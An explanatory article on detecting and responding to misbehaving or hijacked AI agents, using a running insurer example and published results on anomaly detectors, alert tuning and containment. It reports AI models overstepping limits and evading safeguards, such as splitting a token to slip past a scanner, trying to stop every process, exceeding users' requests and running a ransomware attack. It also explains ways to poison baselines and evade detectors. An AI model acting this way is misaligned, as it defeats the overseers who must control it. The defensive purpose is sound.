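Security teams have long used baselines of normal behaviour to find stolen staff accounts. Most employees work regular hours, use the same few applications and sign in from familiar places. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security chief at Exabeam, which sells this kind of monitoring, explains why AI agents don't fit this pattern. An agent may work at 3 a.m. and contact dozens of services within seconds. It may also gain permissions over time, for example when a company allows an agent that previously only looked up information to start business processes.

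An agent's behaviour can also change overnight because of a new model or system prompt. Suppose an update makes the document checker compare three files where it used to read one. Its hourly count rises from 20 to 60, which gives a score of 4, and every copy of the agent sets off an alert the next morning. The insurer should store the model and prompt versions with each baseline and start a new baseline when either changes. It can build a first version of the new baseline before the release by running the updated agent on old tasks.

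An AI agent's tasks vary more than a person's working habits do. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, an analyst may need to know what someone asked the agent to do, whose permissions it used and how the action fitted the assignment. An agent may also exist for only one job. A security chief at a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, too short a time to establish a pattern.

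The same article covers a survey of security professionals in a 2026 report by Abnormal AI, which sells software that detects unusual behaviour. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. About half said their organisations kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for staff sign-ins. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people.

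Those last two answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that some respondents overrated their monitoring. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, and the figures are opinions rather than test results. The sponsor also benefits if companies think they need better baselines. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams find the problem difficult, but it can't show how many attacks they miss.

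### One baseline per agent, role or task

The insurer can compare an agent with its own past, with other agents that do the same job, or with earlier runs of the same task.

| Baseline | Comparison for the 400 reads | Where it works best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per agent | This agent's average of 20 | An agent with one steady job | A new agent, or one that someone hijacked at the start |
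| Per role | Other document checkers | A new agent, or one that behaves differently from its peers | An agent with unusual but legitimate work, or an attack on all of them |
| Per task | One to five files for an invoice check, thousands for a hail review | Jobs of very different sizes | Rare tasks and wrong task labels |

The per-task baseline handles this event best. It would raise an alert at the sixth file if the task was to check one invoice, and no alert if the task was a hail review. It would also solve the problem of the 12 and 412 files, because each kind of job would have its own average.

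This depends on a reliable task label. The application, rather than the model, should set the label based on the button or form the handler used. A person should approve unusually large tasks. Even with these safeguards, an attacker could hide extra reads inside a real hail review, so the insurer would still need the check for unrelated claims.

A separate baseline for each agent on each task would often have too little data. If 20 agents share 30 kinds of task, there are 600 combinations, and many would occur only a few times a year. One baseline per task, shared by all agents in the same role, is probably more practical, with each agent's own history as a second check.

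### New agents and intrusions that look normal

A new agent has no history, so a useful limit may take a long time to learn. If the insurer wants a limit that only one harmless hour in 1,000 exceeds, it needs at least 1,000 hours of records to expect to see one such hour, which is about six weeks for an agent that works around the clock. A job that runs once a year probably won't appear in those records.

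Until then, the insurer can use the role's baseline and fixed rules, and give the new agent fewer permissions. It should also check which of its purchased alerts are active during this period, since Microsoft's alert for unusual sensitive data does not trigger for new applications.

A more serious danger is that an attacker may already be active while the software learns. A baseline built while SesameOp was running would have included the malware's connections to OpenAI as normal activity.

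An attacker can also change a baseline gradually. Suppose the software compares each hour with the previous four weeks, and the attacker increases the agent's reads by 10% a week. If the standard deviation stays at half the average, a typical hour is only about half a standard deviation above the baseline. The agent would reach 400 files an hour after about 31 weeks without a score near 3.

The insurer can reduce this risk by also comparing new activity with an old baseline that someone has reviewed. After 31 weeks, the agent would still score 38 against the original baseline. The insurer should exclude sessions under investigation from the learning data and have a person approve large changes to a baseline. Comparing the agent with others in the same role may also help, unless the attacker has changed them all.

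Updates complicate these precautions because they give the insurer a good reason to discard the old baseline. If an attacker becomes active on the day of an update, the new baseline could include his activity. The insurer would avoid this by building the new baseline from old tasks run in a test environment.

### Systems at Google and OpenAI

Google combines several of these methods in a service for agents that run on its platform. In September 2026 the service was in private preview, and customers had to apply for access. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first scan activity for outliers. A second layer examines the flagged sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of its findings. A third can analyse individual tool calls.

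Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example much like the 400 reads. A user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the number of repeated calls, and a language model in the second layer identifies systematic copying. The service reports a critical case of "resource exhaustion" with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

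A stocktake could produce the same calls, so the verdict depends on whether the system has information about what the user was allowed to do. Google doesn't publish evidence that 95% of the alerts with that score are real, or an overall detection or false-positive rate. It is developing a way for customers to write their own detectors, using ordinary language and fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The insurer could then test a detector on its past hail reviews before using it.

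The statistical first layer keeps costs down. If it passed on 1% of the insurer's 10,000 daily requests, the language model would read only 100. But an attack that looks statistically ordinary never reaches the language model. An attacker who steals one sensitive file in a normal-looking session, for example, might well get past the first layer. If the first layer caught 80% of attacks and the language model recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 72% of attacks.

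The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but some of the reads will have happened before a finding appears. An application can fetch the findings and block later tool calls. The service needs telemetry that includes prompts and answers, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. It works only with logs stored in the United States and agents built with certain versions of Google's Python development kit.

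OpenAI monitors whole sessions when its staff use a model that can work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checks on single actions were not enough. In one case, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner could not detect the complete token. The model had written that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a monitor that read the whole session would have had clear evidence of the evasion.

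OpenAI's new monitor looks for signs that a model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who knows the task and can continue the work if the alarm was false. Leaving the decision to the user would be less suitable if the user were the attacker or just wanted to finish the job.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, but OpenAI gives no figures and warns that the model didn't always repeat the same behaviour. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. Another organisation might reasonably consider that more serious. The first version of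 the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

### Tests on agent traces

Researchers have tested several detectors on public collections of agent sessions. They often report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

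*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that used different information from tool calls, on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector that used only the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments reached an AUROC of 0.640. One that used the text of the arguments and responses reached 0.917. If the insurer leaves this text out of its telemetry, it may lose the most useful evidence.

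The first detector had scored much higher, at 0.898, when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, probably because it had learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. Zavrak's text-based detector also had trouble with small changes. In one run it caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both a tool's input and its output, but only 36.8% of the 57 that altered just the input. It might miss an attack that replaced one bank account number with another.

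Abbasi and colleagues, who were not promoting a detector of their own, ran the broadest comparison. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions, then tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of five models. They also tested AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either dataset. The two middle columns of the table show the share of AgentDrift sessions that each detector flagged.

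| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General measures, such as session length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.482 |
| The same, plus how often the agent used each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.473 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.513 |
| Meaning of each step's text, converted to numbers | 0.998 | 79.6% | 0.1% | 0.481 |
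| Word counts from the full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 0.520 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.930 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.934 |

All five trained detectors did no better than guessing on AgentDojo. The two that read the full text got near-perfect results on AgentDrift because of peculiarities in how its sessions were written. AgentDojo has similar peculiarities. At least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and none of its harmless ones.

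AlignmentCheck kept working on the second collection, perhaps because it compares actions with the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. But Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may look better than it would elsewhere. The same combination flagged 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions. False-alarm rates matter more when attacks are rare. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only about 24% of the sequence model's alerts on AgentDrift would be for real attacks.

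The trained sequence model also performed poorly when it could not recognise tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and it flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions. Randomly hiding a fifth of the names during training kept false alarms to 7% or less. An insurer that adds a tool every month should ask a vendor whether its detector was trained in a similar way.

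Some detectors also relied on details that an attacker can control. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text reduced the sequence model's detection rate from 68.2% to zero, but the researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. They ran no other tests of attackers trying to avoid detection, and only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they examined included such a test.

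Neither study used a company's own traffic or tested Google's or Microsoft's product. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's alert threshold on their own traffic before trusting it, because a detector validated on one dataset may not work on their agents.

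## How are alerts tuned so that analysts can use them?

A detector that wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand can still overwhelm a security team with false alarms, because nearly all sessions are harmless. In 2000, Axelsson analyzed this problem for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, and the fallacy is judging an alert without considering that share.

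### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a large company's AI services handle a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Sessions per day | Share flagged | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, so precision is about 0.9%. At ten minutes an alert, checking them all takes 168 hours of work a day, which is a full shift for each of 21 analysts.

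Reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising the detection rate. If the detector caught all ten harmful sessions, precision would rise only to 1.0%. If it instead flagged a tenth as many harmless sessions, precision would rise to 8.3% and the analysts' work would fall to 18 hours.

If the rates stay the same, a smaller company gets fewer alerts, but the same share of them are real. With 10,000 requests a day, the insurer would receive about ten false alerts a day and a real one every eleven days. Its analysts could check each day's alerts in under two hours, but after a week of false alarms they might not look closely.

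Axelsson's example was a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

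He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff can tolerate. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on 1,053 programmers paid as testers. While they worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were approving commands in a test environment, so the figures may not apply to analysts who investigate alerts. Anthropic also used the study to promote an automatic alternative.

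A security team can check its own analysts for the same decline. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists three signs of alert fatigue: analysts mark too many harmless events as malicious, leave too many alerts without a decision, or become less accurate during a shift.

### Adding a second stage

A second check can remove many false alerts before an analyst sees them, as in Google's monitoring service for agents. Suppose this check passes on 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. Analysts would then receive about 58 alerts a day, eight of them real.

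The 5% figure would normally come from tests on ordinary harmless sessions. Using it here assumes that the two stages err independently, so that the second stage wrongly flags the same share of harmless sessions whether or not the first stage flagged them. That is often untrue, because the 1,000 false alerts come from the harmless sessions that most resemble attacks. For example, both stages could flag an engineer's approved test of password defences if neither has a record of the approval. The last row of the table shows the result if the second stage keeps 40% of these difficult cases.

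| | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| Two stages, independent errors | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 10 |
| Two stages, similar errors | 8.1 | 400 | 2% | 68 |

Similar errors may matter less among the real alerts. The first stage probably caught the more obvious attacks, so the second stage might keep more than 90% of those attacks.

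Anthropic has published measurements of a two-stage detector in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
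|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, among 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, even though both stages use the same model and see the same input apart from the final instruction. Anthropic doesn't report how the second stage performs on actions the first didn't flag, so we can't tell whether the two stages' errors are independent. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

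In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the detector correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

Other systems learn the second check from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) cites one that closes harmless alerts automatically and reportedly misses few real ones. But if tired analysts dismissed real attacks, the system could learn to do the same.

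### Snowflake's review of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026 the data-storage company Snowflake published a review of a detector that reads whole agent sessions and is designed to find people who misuse agents for hacking. Snowflake tested it on a fixed set of its internal data. Reviewers compared the original request with the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
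|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was 3.4%, or one confirmed case for every 29 flagged sessions. It would be only 8.0% even if both candidates and all 26 unresolved cases were real. The confirmed cases included people deliberately misusing AI and agents going beyond what their users had apparently asked. Some were attempts that other controls had blocked.

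Most flagged sessions contained legitimate work, such as security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and telemetry analysis, that used the same methods as an attack. An engineer checking whether outsiders can reach a database runs much the same commands as an outsider trying to reach it. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence could make up for missing context. It now plans to show reviewers, before an alert goes any further, who owns the work, who authorised it, what the user requested and what effect the work had.

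Ordinary security rules have this problem too. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% corresponded to real attacks, or two to thirteen a day. In 49% of alerts, the rule had correctly recognised the activity, but the activity had a business reason. Making a rule more precise about which command ran wouldn't remove those alerts.

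Snowflake's review can't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed, because the reviewers saw only sessions the detector had selected. Snowflake doesn't report the total number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate. It warns that the results don't represent accuracy in everyday use.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions would help only if misses were fairly common. If reviewers checked 1,000 and found nothing, up to about 0.3% of unflagged sessions could still be harmful, or about 3,000 in a million. Snowflake also reports 98.2% accuracy with faster models but doesn't explain how it measured this. If only ten sessions in a million were harmful, a detector that never raised an alert would still be 99.999% accurate.

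Codenotary, which sells monitoring software for agents, reports a much larger figure. According to Techzine, the company claims that about 7% of more than three million daily interactions triggered detections, or some 210,000 a day. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take 35,000 hours a day. The detections include leaked passwords and prompt injection, but also breaches of company policy, repeated retries and heavy token use. Codenotary doesn't say how many detections anyone confirmed, so the figure shows how often the software's rules fire across its customers, not how often agents cause harm.

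### A tuning procedure

The insurer can use these results to tune its alarm for sessions in which the claims assistant opens more than twenty unrelated claimants' files.

#### Choose the harms and replay past traffic

The insurer should first list the harms it wants to stop, such as claimants' details leaving the company or an unauthorised change to a payment. For each harm, it should decide what an analyst would do with an alert. If the analyst would do nothing, the signal belongs on a dashboard. Operations staff can handle many of the retries and high token counts in Codenotary's total.

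Next, the insurer should run the alarm on stored records, including those from busy periods such as a hailstorm, and count how many alerts it would have raised each day with limits of five, twenty and fifty claimants. Snowflake fixes the data, prompts, models and settings for each test run, which makes it easier to tell why two runs differ. It also records a model error or unreadable answer as a failure. If the insurer counted these as harmless sessions, a broken detector would raise few alerts and appear to work well.

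Someone then has to read a sample of the alerts and give a reason for each verdict. It helps to separate alerts caused by authorised work from those caused by errors in the rule. When the work was authorised, the rule needs more context, such as the name of the manager who ordered a hail review. An error may mean that the rule is misreading a field.

#### Plant test events

Replaying old traffic measures the workload but reveals little about missed attacks, because the records may contain no attacks or may contain ones that nobody noticed. The insurer therefore needs to create harmful sessions with invented claimants. It could repeat the invoice attack with forty files, with fifteen, and with the files spread over several sessions.

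Even if the alarm catches twenty out of twenty such tests, its true detection rate on similar attacks could be as low as 86%. The tests also don't measure how well it detects kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

Some tests should stay hidden from the people who tune the detector. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions to test Anthropic's auto mode. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7% after it improved the detector. Improvement on the secret set suggests that the detector had not just learned the examples Anthropic had seen.

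The insurer should also let a few planted alerts reach the analysts' queue. If the detector flags the fake theft and an analyst closes it as routine, lowering the threshold will make the problem worse.

#### Set thresholds by cost and capacity

A missed attack and a needless investigation have very different consequences, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out. To compare them, suppose the company with a million daily sessions made its detector stricter, so that it caught 70% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.01% of harmless ones. Each day, analysts would receive seven real alerts and 100 false ones, which would take about 18 hours to investigate. The original setting catches two more attacks a day but requires another 150 hours of investigation, or 75 hours for each extra attack.

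At $60 an hour, each extra attack caught would cost $4,500. If an average attack cost the company $50,000 and a prompt response prevented most of the loss, the looser setting would be worth the money. But a team with only 20 hours a day for alerts would need more staff or a second stage first, because it couldn't read them all.

Alert volumes vary and often exceed what analysts can handle, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), which aims to forecast busy periods so that managers can arrange extra help. If the insurer gets 60 alerts on a normal day and 200 after a storm, a threshold based on the average will leave a backlog just when a bulk theft is easiest to hide. Analysts can avoid a fixed cut-off by working down a ranked queue from the most serious alert until their time runs out.

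#### Weight by reach and group related alerts

The ranking should account for what an agent can do. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Snowflake cites, the riskiest agents are those that combine untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The claims assistant combines all three, so an alert about it should rank above the same alert about the letter-sorting model, which can label letters but can't send anything to an outsider.

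Alerts from the same session should appear together as one case. An analyst who sees all three kinds of alert from the theft of 3,000 claims is less likely to dismiss them than three analysts who each see only one kind.

*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on eight collections of conventional security alerts and ranked the alerts by five features, alone and in combination. The table gives the average AUROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

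| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The rule's severity level | 0.72 |
| Many alerts on one machine or address within a minute | 0.81 |
| Several kinds of alert on one machine or address within an hour | 0.87 |
| A kind of alert that is rare that day | 0.48 |
| Alerts at irregular times | 0.57 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

In the collection where real alerts were rarest, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, compared with an average of 28.6 for a ranking by severity alone. Analysts could therefore find nearly all the real alerts by reviewing a tenth of the collection, but only about 5% of the alerts they reviewed would be real.

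The poor result for rarity is a reason to be cautious about alerts for anything an agent does for the first time. It may not apply to every such alert, because Uetz and colleagues looked back no further than a day. Seven of the eight collections came from test networks with simulated users, and the study didn't cover AI agents. The best rankings also relied on what happened after an alert, which would delay it by about half an hour. With only earlier alerts, the average fell to 0.75. The study left out weights for important machines or users because people choose these subjectively, so the case for weighting by an agent's reach rests on reasoning rather than on the study's measurements.

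#### Give every suppression an expiry date

When a rule keeps flagging legitimate work, analysts often add an exception, or suppression, that tells the rule to ignore that activity. Dhananjeyan and U traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules. Their software counted 1,642 changes that added exceptions and 304 that removed them. An estimated 86.7% of the exceptions were still in force after three years. In a check against changes that one of the researchers labelled by hand, about 83% of the additions the software found were genuine.

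Exceptions lasted just as long on rules that provided the only coverage of an attack technique. Dhananjeyan and U suggest this is because analysts usually review a rule when it fires. An exception stops the rule from firing, so nothing prompts anyone to reconsider the exception.

Attackers can sometimes make their activity match an exception. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the exceptions based on file paths if the attacker chose the right file name. Dhananjeyan and U recommend first reviewing exceptions that are both broad and easy to satisfy, which made up 12.3% of the total. Another 18.4% were narrow and required special privileges, and the team can leave those alone. The study covered public rules, so it doesn't show whether attackers used any of these gaps.

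Exempting every session that mentions "hail review" would be dangerous for the insurer, because a fraudster can write those words in an invoice. Exempting tasks that a manager approved in the application is safer, because that approval is much harder to fake. Each exception should name an owner and a reason and expire after, say, 90 days. The owner can then replay recent traffic without the exception to see whether the insurer still needs it. No study cited here has tested whether expiry dates reduce missed attacks, but the Sigma history shows that exceptions without an expiry date are rarely removed.

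Lists of trusted destinations need the same treatment. According to Anthropic, telling auto mode which code repositories and web domains a company trusts stops it from blocking routine work. If the insurer trusted its whole file-transfer service, it would also trust the fraudster's account there, so the list should name the loss adjusters' accounts instead.

#### Retest after every change

Updates can disrupt alert rules as well as baselines. After any change to the model, prompt or tools, the insurer should repeat every planted attack when it reruns old tasks to rebuild its baselines. It should also repeat the replay and the planted attacks after changing the detector. In Apollo's tests, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the previous version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the previous version had caught. Retesting only the old misses would not have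 revealed the new ones. The insurer should also run a small set of tests every week, in case the provider has changed a hosted model.

### Alert or block?

An analyst can close a false alert without the user knowing, but a false block interrupts someone's work. If Snowflake's detector had blocked every session it flagged, it would have stopped 561 authorised sessions along with the 21 confirmed cases. The documentation for Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails* describes a setting that only logs detections, so customers can evaluate them before turning on blocking.

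However, alerts are often too slow. Only an automatic block can stop something as small and quick as the theft of the forty claimants' bank details.

Whether to alert or block depends partly on what happens after a mistake. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it asks the user, or ends the program if no user is present. A false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 4,000 mistakes in a million actions a day. Analysts would need 667 hours to check these as alerts, whereas most blocks would only require the agent to retry once. However, if errors were independent, a session of 100 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block.

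Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker compromise than it sounds. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that many approve them without reading. The insurer should reserve approval requests for rare, serious actions such as a bulk export.

There is limited evidence on how much harm auto mode's blocking prevents. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without auto mode, so the models' own resistance probably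 explains most of this result.

For the claims assistant, the insurer could block any draft that contains another claimant's account number. A wrongly blocked draft would delay the handler by a minute, because she could write the email herself. The insurer could hold an upload to an unapproved account until a supervisor reviews it. A high number of file reads should only raise an alert until replay and planted tests show that the rule can recognise hail reviews. Each block should also be logged in the SIEM, and repeated blocks in one session should alert an analyst, since a blocked agent may try another route, as Codex did with its Python download.

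## What does a security team do when an alert fires?

In the theft of 3,000 claims, the alarm on unrelated claimants fires at 14:06:25 and the files leave the company at 14:32:05. An analyst who opens the alert at once has about 25 minutes to work out what is happening and stop the upload. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US government's general guide to this work, recommends a quick first review to confirm that an incident has occurred and estimate its severity and urgency. Teams should prioritise incidents rather than handle them in the order they arrive, and can rank them by the importance of the system, the data at risk, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover.

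### Five questions about the alert

The analyst first checks what the handler asked the assistant to do. The application's trace shows that at 14:05:50 the handler asked whether the invoice for one car was complete, and no manager had approved a hail review. The assistant may offer another explanation, but that explanation could be made up if the assistant has been hijacked.

The team next checks whose permissions the agent used. The agent made the export with its own one-hour token, obtained during the handler's session at 14:06:09. The token's limits show how bad the incident could become. If it gives access to every motor claim, the team has to plan for the loss of all of them.

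The analyst then lists any changes the agent made, because a new mail-forwarding rule, a saved note, a scheduled job or an altered payment detail could keep causing harm after the agent stops. So far this agent has only read files.

The most urgent question is whether the agent is still running. An agent reading two claims a second would expose another 600 claimants during five minutes of investigation. If the alert doesn't show whether the agent is running, the analyst should check that before anything else. If the agent is running, she should take a first containment step before answering the other questions.

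Finally, the team looks for other cases. It can search for sessions that opened the same invoice, other emails from the sender and uploads to the same account. NIST warns that a team that skips this search may underestimate the incident and let it continue unnoticed on other systems. The model provider may also have seen the same hidden text in other customers' requests.

Megas and colleagues recommend that organisations set criteria for triaging AI incidents and create new categories for them. Their draft doesn't propose any, so each organisation has to write its own.

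### Four possible causes

An outside attacker, a user misusing their access, an agent exceeding its task and a software fault can all produce the same 3,000 reads. The table shows how the team can tell them apart.

| Cause | Evidence for it | What could mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | The instruction came from an outsider's document, or a key was in use at an unfamiliar address | The handler may have sent herself the document from a private account |
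| Misusing user | The handler's own prompts ask for the files, from her usual laptop | A thief may control her signed-in browser |
| Agent exceeding its task | The model requested the export, but nothing in its input told it to | The log may lack the document or saved note that contained the instruction |
| Software fault | The model requested one claim and the code exported 3,000, or every copy did the same after an update | An attacker may have changed the code |

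The hidden text in the invoice points to an outside attacker. Without the exact text that the model received, the team could easily have blamed the agent. Causes can also combine. The fraudster's instruction worked partly because a design fault in the application let the assistant upload files to any account at the file-transfer service. NIST advises teams to look for such underlying causes as well as the person responsible.

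The team doesn't need to know the cause before it stops the upload, because in all four cases 3,000 claims shouldn't go to an account that nobody approved. The later steps depend on the cause. After an attack, the team replaces keys and looks for other victims. If it suspects the handler, it involves the legal and personnel departments. If an agent exceeded its task, the team narrows the agent's permissions, and if the software was faulty, the team restores the previous version.

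Investigators sometimes leave an intruder active for a while to learn more. NIST describes this as a trade-off between observing the intruder and returning quickly to normal work. At two claims a second, an intruder left active can soon do a lot of damage, and the recorded trace already contains most of what the team would learn by watching.

### Containment from mild to strong

| Step | Effect on the export | Side effects |
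|---|---|---|
| Require approval for risky actions | Holds the upload until a supervisor decides | Work slows down, and a tired supervisor may approve the upload |
| Switch to read-only | Blocks changes and deletions, but the reads continue | Handlers can't save drafts, and some updates may be left half finished |
| Cut egress | Keeps the files inside the company | Loss adjusters stop receiving files. A broad cut also stops model calls and the delivery of logs |
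| Revoke credentials | Prevents new tokens, but old ones may still work | Other programs that share the key fail |
| Pause the agent | Stops its next step | Open tasks stall, while sub-agents and scheduled jobs may continue |
| Shut down the service | Stops every session | All 500 handlers work by hand, and the shutdown may erase evidence |

The mildest effective step depends on the harm. Read-only access would stop a fraudulent payment, but it would do little against this theft, which only requires reading data. The best response is probably to block uploads to the fraudster's account and pause the one session involved. Loss adjusters would still receive their files, and nearly all the handlers could keep working.

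The guidance offers principles for these steps but few specifics. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "trigger-action protocols", which automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but they don't specify which behaviour should trigger which restriction. They also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and that systems keep some functions working when others fail. Megas and colleagues write in one column of their response table that methods for containing AI incidents "remain the same", although speed makes containment more important. In another column, they call for AI-specific steps, such as quickly removing a compromised agent's autonomy and privileges.

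Someone must also have the authority to act. NIST advises organisations to state in their policy who may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that senior managers may keep the decision on critical services. The insurer could sensibly let the analyst on duty pause any single agent or session without approval. Shutting down the whole claims assistant would need a manager's approval, so the insurer should make sure a manager can be reached at any hour.

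### Why revocation can take an hour

Cancelling a credential doesn't always stop a program that has already used it to sign in. Many services check only that the login system signed a token and that the token hasn't expired, not whether anyone has cancelled it since. If an agent makes one call a second with a token valid for an hour, and an administrator disables its account after five minutes, the agent can still make 3,300 calls before the token expires.

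The same delay would let the claims theft continue after revocation. By 14:11:15 the assistant has read 600 claims. If the analyst then disables its account but the document store keeps accepting the token until 15:06:09, the assistant will finish reading the other 2,400 claims at 14:31:15 and upload everything.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay. With a five-minute token, an agent that makes one call a second could make at most 300 more calls, but it would have to renew the token twelve times an hour. The store could instead check every request with the login system, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. This adds a little time to each read, and the store stops working if the login system fails. The agencies also warn about services that save an "allow" decision and reuse it after conditions change. The insurer should therefore cancel a test agent's access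 while it is working and measure how long its calls keep succeeding.

Some access doesn't depend on the token. An open connection, such as the reverse shell that stayed open for 22 hours on one of the hijacked Ray clusters, may survive a password change. The team has to close open connections and delete scheduled jobs separately.

### The JADEPUFFER ransomware

Attackers can also use agents, which may leave a security team very little time to respond. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion campaign that Sysdig's researchers captured. The attacker broke into a server through an unpatched flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, then used that server to attack a second company server that held a database and a configuration service. Clark believes a language model ran the whole operation.

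The timestamps show the model correcting a mistake. At 19:34:24 it created an administrator account for the configuration service, probably with a faulty password record. Its login failed at 19:34:36. It tested two possible explanations and, 31 seconds after the failure, sent a program that deleted the account and recreated it correctly. The login worked 11 seconds later.

An analyst alerted by the failed login would have had 42 seconds before the attacker controlled a working administrator account. Even that alert would have come late, because the attacker already had full access to the database. Other steps were slower, such as the model's search for a way out of the database's container, which took about eight minutes. Clark doesn't say how long the whole attack took, so it isn't clear whether a team that responded in ten minutes could have saved the data.

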